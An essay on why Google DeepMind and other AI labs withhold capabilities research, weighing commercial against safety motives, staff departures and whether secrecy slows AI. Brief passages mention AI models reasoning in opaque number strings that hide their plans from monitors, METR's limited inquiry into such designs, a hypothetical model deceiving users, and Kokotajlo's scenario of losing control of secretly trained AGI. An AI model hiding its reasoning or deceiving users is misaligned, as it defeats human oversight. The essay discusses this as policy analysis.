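Hassabis has often cited misuse as a reason to be less open. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), he said that open sourcing was not "a panacea" and that developers should study their systems before releasing them. In early 2024, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google had published thousands of papers, but asked how anyone could stop criminals or rogue states from repurposing open-source systems. He asked almost the same question in a February interview with Axios (2025).

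These remarks are mostly about models. Someone who downloads a model can use it immediately, but someone who reads a paper on training models still needs data, engineers and a great deal of computing power. A rogue state might have all of these, so Hassabis's worry could extend to papers, but he did not make that argument in these interviews. About six weeks before the *Financial Times* described the embargo, he told Axios that Google had published "almost all of our innovations" and that this sped up progress.

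He came closer on Google DeepMind's own podcast in 2024, where he said that openness is nearly always good, but that technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, including AGI, are an exception. He thought openness was fine for now and would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems were better at acting on their own. On that timetable the danger would start in 2026 at the earliest. Google began restricting papers in 2023, so this can't have been its main reason.

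Other AI leaders did apply the argument to research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that his company had been "wrong" to share its work so widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported both his comment and Dean's instruction, which was motivated by competition.

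In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that there is "so much commercial pressure" that companies can't share some things as openly as before. He called this "a shame", though understandable. He also thought it might be good that AI was not advancing faster, and he believes that less sharing is one of the things slowing it down. So he sees a possible safety benefit in secrecy, but it is a side effect of companies' commercial decisions.

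Hassabis's explanation is the best evidence about motive, because he ran DeepMind and had a strong incentive to cite safety instead. He was speaking about the industry in general, and DeepMind may have made a few decisions for other reasons. But his explanation matches Dean's instruction and what the researchers told the *Financial Times*. Safety probably played little part in the new rules.

### Departures and paper counts

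The rules may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff using public information, estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the ratio in 2025 was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

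Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. That is plausible, but much else happened in those three years. Current and former employees told Nolan about competitors' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public. One former engineer said people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google. The BBC also spoke to DeepMind staff who had resigned over military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

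Of the researchers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, more than went to any other company. A security researcher like Carlini might gain a lot by moving there, but someone who wanted to publish a better way of training models would gain little. The publication rules also don't obviously explain why 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors, who worked on predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. The embargo was on generative AI, and DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects.

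Counts of published papers can't show how much DeepMind is withholding. In spring 2023, the *Post* found nearly 500 studies published since 2019 on Google Research's website, a little over 100 a year, and Fox Business counted 161 papers since 2016 in OpenAI's archive, slightly more than 20 a year. Google was publishing more than OpenAI, but these figures date from the start of the restrictions, so they can't show what effect the restrictions had. Later totals could mislead too. A six-month embargo reduces the number of papers only during its first six months, after which they come out at the old rate, half a year late. A company could also withhold its ten most valuable results each year and still publish hundreds of others.

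In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations. Dean left Google the same month to start a company. No change to the publication rules seems to have become public since then.

Employees have also been arguing about a clause in many of their contracts that forbids them to disparage the company, and dozens joined an internal discussion group about it. One told the *Washington Post* that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Google says it doesn't apply the clause to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers want it to change the old contracts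 too. Although the clause doesn't cover scientific papers, it could stop a researcher who found a safety problem in Gemini from criticizing the company publicly instead of publishing a paper.

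## Does withholding capabilities research make AI safer?

### The case for withholding

If a company keeps a better training method to itself, its rivals get the method later. AI as a whole then improves more slowly, and safety researchers have more time to learn how to control it before it becomes dangerous. Secrecy helps only if every step of this argument holds, and the least certain step is that the whole field slows down.

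Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, praised DeepMind in 2023 for avoiding publicity. He thought it had probably chosen not to make AGI look exciting, since it could have publicized AlphaStar, its system for playing StarCraft II, far more. He only suspected that DeepMind was also withholding research, and he was sad that it had published Chinchilla. He advised people not to do capabilities research, but told those who insisted to do it somewhere that could keep the results private. He expects an AI arms race to kill everyone, so he places great value on even a short delay.

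Soares was mainly praising DeepMind for avoiding hype. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now keep many of their methods secret but still create plenty of hype, so they have followed only part of his advice.

Hassabis's remark to Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing" is also weaker support for secrecy than it seems. He said people have a lot to think through before AGI arrives, from commercial to philosophical questions. But he was discussing a shortage of memory chips as well as the decline of open research, and he didn't estimate how much either had slowed AI down.

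The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different argument for secrecy, which works even if the field doesn't slow down. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he wrote that openness makes the race between developers closer. Suppose some essential safety work takes six months and can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind by doing it. The same applies to safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. Bostrom thought this effect on the race mattered more than openness's effect on the speed of AI development, which he expected to be modest.

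Withholding capabilities research protects a careless company's lead as well as a careful one's. Even a careful company's lead makes AI safer only if the company uses the extra time for safety work instead of building the next model sooner.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Companies A and B each spend $100 million on training every six months. On 1 January, A discovers a method that halves the cost of training, so its money now buys twice as much. If nobody tells B about the method, B's engineers find it themselves on 1 July. The table shows how much training each company gets in a year, priced at what it would have cost with the old method.

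| What A does | A's training | B's training |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | $400 million | $400 million |
| Publishes after six months | $400 million | $300 million |
| Never publishes | $400 million | $300 million |

The embargo and permanent secrecy have the same effect on B, because B finds the method on the day the embargo ends. If B needed a year to find it, permanent secrecy would cost B another $100 million worth of training. A university group that could never find the method alone would get it after six months under the embargo, but never under permanent secrecy.

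A gets the same amount of training in every case. If A is already ahead, withholding its research leaves B further behind but doesn't change how good the world's best model is at the end of the year. If B is ahead, B has the best model, so withholding does slow the frontier, at least until A overtakes B. Anthropic was behind OpenAI when it announced its policy in 2023, but it was in the lead by September 2026. The policy therefore had a better chance of slowing the frontier in 2023 than it has now.

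If every company keeps its methods secret, the leader slows down too, which is presumably what Hassabis had in mind. Suppose five companies each find a different way to halve the cost of training, and the savings multiply. If they all publish, each can train a model for one thirty-second of the old price, but if none does, each pays half the old price until it finds the other four methods itself. But a company that can keep an invention to itself earns more from it, and may therefore spend more on research. Bostrom could not say whether a general rule of openness would speed up AI or slow it down, though he thought that one developer choosing to be more open would probably speed it up.

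The effect of withholding research depends on how much progress comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a difficult general-knowledge test came from computing power, methods shared across the industry, and company-specific advantages. At the frontier, they attributed 80–90% of performance to computing power. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

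These figures probably exaggerate the role of computing power. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that was much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. It also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relies on outsiders' guesses about how some companies trained their models. But even if computing power's share were much smaller, a company couldn't slow progress at the frontier very much by hiding its methods.

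Methods mattered more for small, cheap models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to the drop. So secrecy may do more to stop other developers from cheaply reproducing existing abilities than to delay new ones. That could reduce misuse, but it does little to address the worries of people like Soares about the most advanced systems.

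### How long secrets last

Albergotti asked people at leading AI companies how secrecy affects progress, and they tended to say it doesn't. They said researchers change jobs so often that the companies might as well publish. This argument has some merit, because a researcher who spent a year finding out which of ten ideas works will still know the answer when she joins a new employer, even if she takes no documents with her.

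But staff moves don't spread ideas evenly. Anthropic gains far more researchers than it loses, many of them from DeepMind, so it is well placed to learn other companies' methods and keep its own. Mertens and colleagues also found lasting differences between companies in how much performance they get from the same computing power, and concluded that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Some of those differences may come from better data or more skilful engineers rather than secret methods. The estimate for Anthropic is too imprecise to show that it had any advantage over small developers.

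Rivals can also find a method independently, particularly when they are working on the same problems. How long this takes is hard to measure, because companies rarely disclose that they have found a method a competitor withheld.

GPT-3 shows that the public record can be misleading about how quickly AI labs catch up with each other. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, seven months later. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so anyone relying on announcements would have thought it took 19 months to catch up. Nobody released a model as good as GPT-3 that outsiders could download until 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Secrecy doesn't explain most of that wait, because OpenAI had already published the main ideas. Training such a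 model also cost millions of dollars and took engineers with rare skills.

A method that Anthropic or Google DeepMind withholds can also become public if another developer discovers and publishes it. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers the designs of ten open-weight models released in January and February 2026 alone, and any of their developers could do this.

Open weights do not always come with an explanation, though. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with a launch post instead of a technical report (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot said it had reworked its training software so that adding computing power to reinforcement learning gave stable returns. Competitors would want to know how. Once they have the weights, they can study the model's design, but the weights don't contain the training software or a record of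 failed experiments.

Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. Raschka took the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

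The 93-day gap does not establish that secret methods leak in three months. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because 29 more days passed. Two models can also get the same score by different methods. A company that is behind can make up for a worse method by using more computing power or by training on a stronger model's answers. It may also already know the method and be waiting for chips. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

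The gap does show that secrecy hasn't given the leading companies a long lead in what their models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up, and allows that secret methods could slow them substantially. In that model, they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress continues to be shared.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy may delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies this for the release of model weights. The paper assumes that well-resourced attackers who are refused a model look for a substitute, for example by stealing one or using a foreign one. Defenders also look for substitutes, but have fewer ways to get them. Someone who finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year has an e^(−λt) chance of still having none after t years. At Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for attackers and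 0.70 for defenders, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year.

Those rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Casual criminals have almost no other way to get a powerful model, so a release helps them most. But his reasoning also applies to research methods, with rival companies as the attackers and outside safety researchers as the defenders. A rival can hire someone who knows the method or run hundreds of experiments to find it, while a university group can do neither. Secrecy could therefore delay outside safety researchers longer than it delays rival companies.

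Whether withholding capabilities research slows safety research depends on what is withheld. Safety researchers would learn very little about how a model behaves from a cheaper way to train the same model. But if a company changes a model so that it reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, the model may become more capable, and researchers lose one of the main ways to check what it is planning. Outsiders need to know about such a change, even if the company considers it capabilities research.

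METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta whether they used such designs, and all four said they did not. In *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), the METR employee who ran that investigation wrote that every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. The evaluators couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so they had little chance of discovering a problem they hadn't already thought of. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

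The companies could also redact what they had told METR. For months only a small group at METR could see all the answers, and when its members could finally talk to other experts, they heard a series of considerations they had missed. Academic researchers have even less access. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that secrecy about training data has made even models with public weights harder to study.

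Bostrom argued that more openness would help safety researchers less than it helps people doing capabilities research, because safety researchers already tend to share their work. This argument is convincing for methods that only make training cheaper, but much less so for changes to how a model reasons or to the behaviour its developers reward.

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is more worried about who would be in charge. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, he argued that a company that built AGI would probably hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Their mistakes could lead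 to a loss of control over the system, but even if they kept control, they would have more power than anyone in history.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind when he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing even if the American public didn't. He proposed that companies publish how capable their best internal models are and why they believe them to be safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He still wanted to keep the weights away from terrorists. His proposal wouldn't require companies to reveal how they train their models, so Anthropic could accept all of it and keep its 2023 policy.

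He has since gone further, calling in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox for "total research transparency" so that AI projects would stop hoarding secrets. This is part of a plan his organisation published in July 2026 to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate AI jointly, and everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could, such as training code, but not the weights. Governments could then ban work that looked dangerous. Without that power, publishing all the training code would mostly help everyone go faster, so the plan doesn't show that a company should open up on its own. The METR employee, who likes the idea, admits that it would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China.

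Publishing capabilities research might not spread power very widely. If everyone knows the same methods, the developer with the most chips has the advantage, and only a few companies can afford enough to compete.

The other common objection is that secrecy holds back useful technology. After the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's new rules, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, warned that researchers in many industries would lose access to DeepMind's work. She told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules (*DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Iris.ai is developing an AI system for scientific research, so it stands to gain when a much richer company publishes its discoveries.

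She may still be right, but Soares could agree with everything she says and be pleased, because withholding is meant to slow progress. AlphaFold is a harder case for him. It helps people find drugs and does little to bring AGI closer, so withholding it would have sacrificed a large benefit for almost no gain in safety. However, the reported embargo covers generative AI and might not have applied to AlphaFold.

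### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

Outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a cheaper training method for safety or for profit, because both are reasons to keep it secret. The company itself probably couldn't say how much each reason contributed to its decision.

Companies can also share research out of self-interest. In an early OpenAI email, which Willison (2024) reproduced, Sutskever argued that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware might use the science to build an unsafe system. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". So how much a company publishes doesn't reliably show whether its motives are selfish.

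Outsiders can learn more from cases where the two motives would lead a company to act differently, such as when publishing a safety result would hurt the company. Suppose its researchers find that its model deceives users more often than a competitor's, or discover a cheap way to stop any model from helping to make weapons. A company that cares mostly about safety would publish both, while one that only wants to win would withhold the finding about deception and keep the weapons safeguard to itself as a selling point. Because outsiders can't see withheld papers, this test depends partly on former employees, like those who described DeepMind's reportedly blocked paper on ChatGPT.

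Lost revenue is good evidence of a safety motive when a company holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did in 2022. It is much weaker evidence when a company holds back research, because the company can still profit from a method it doesn't publish. It may lose a few researchers who want to publish, but it would lose them whatever its motive was. If a company believed a discovery would speed up AI dangerously and left it out of its own next model, that would be stronger evidence, because the decision would be hard to explain commercially.

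A company could also let outside evaluators see what it withholds. Commercial secrecy requires keeping a method from competitors, but not from a few evaluators who have promised not to share it. A company that refuses even them may be afraid of leaks, which is reasonable when researchers change jobs so often, but it can't expect outsiders to believe that it withholds research for safety. Outsiders can infer less about a company's motives when it grants access than when it refuses, since a purely commercial company might grant access to improve its reputation. Access is still useful, because evaluators who can ask how a company trains its models may find a danger that the company has missed, whatever its reasons for not publishing.
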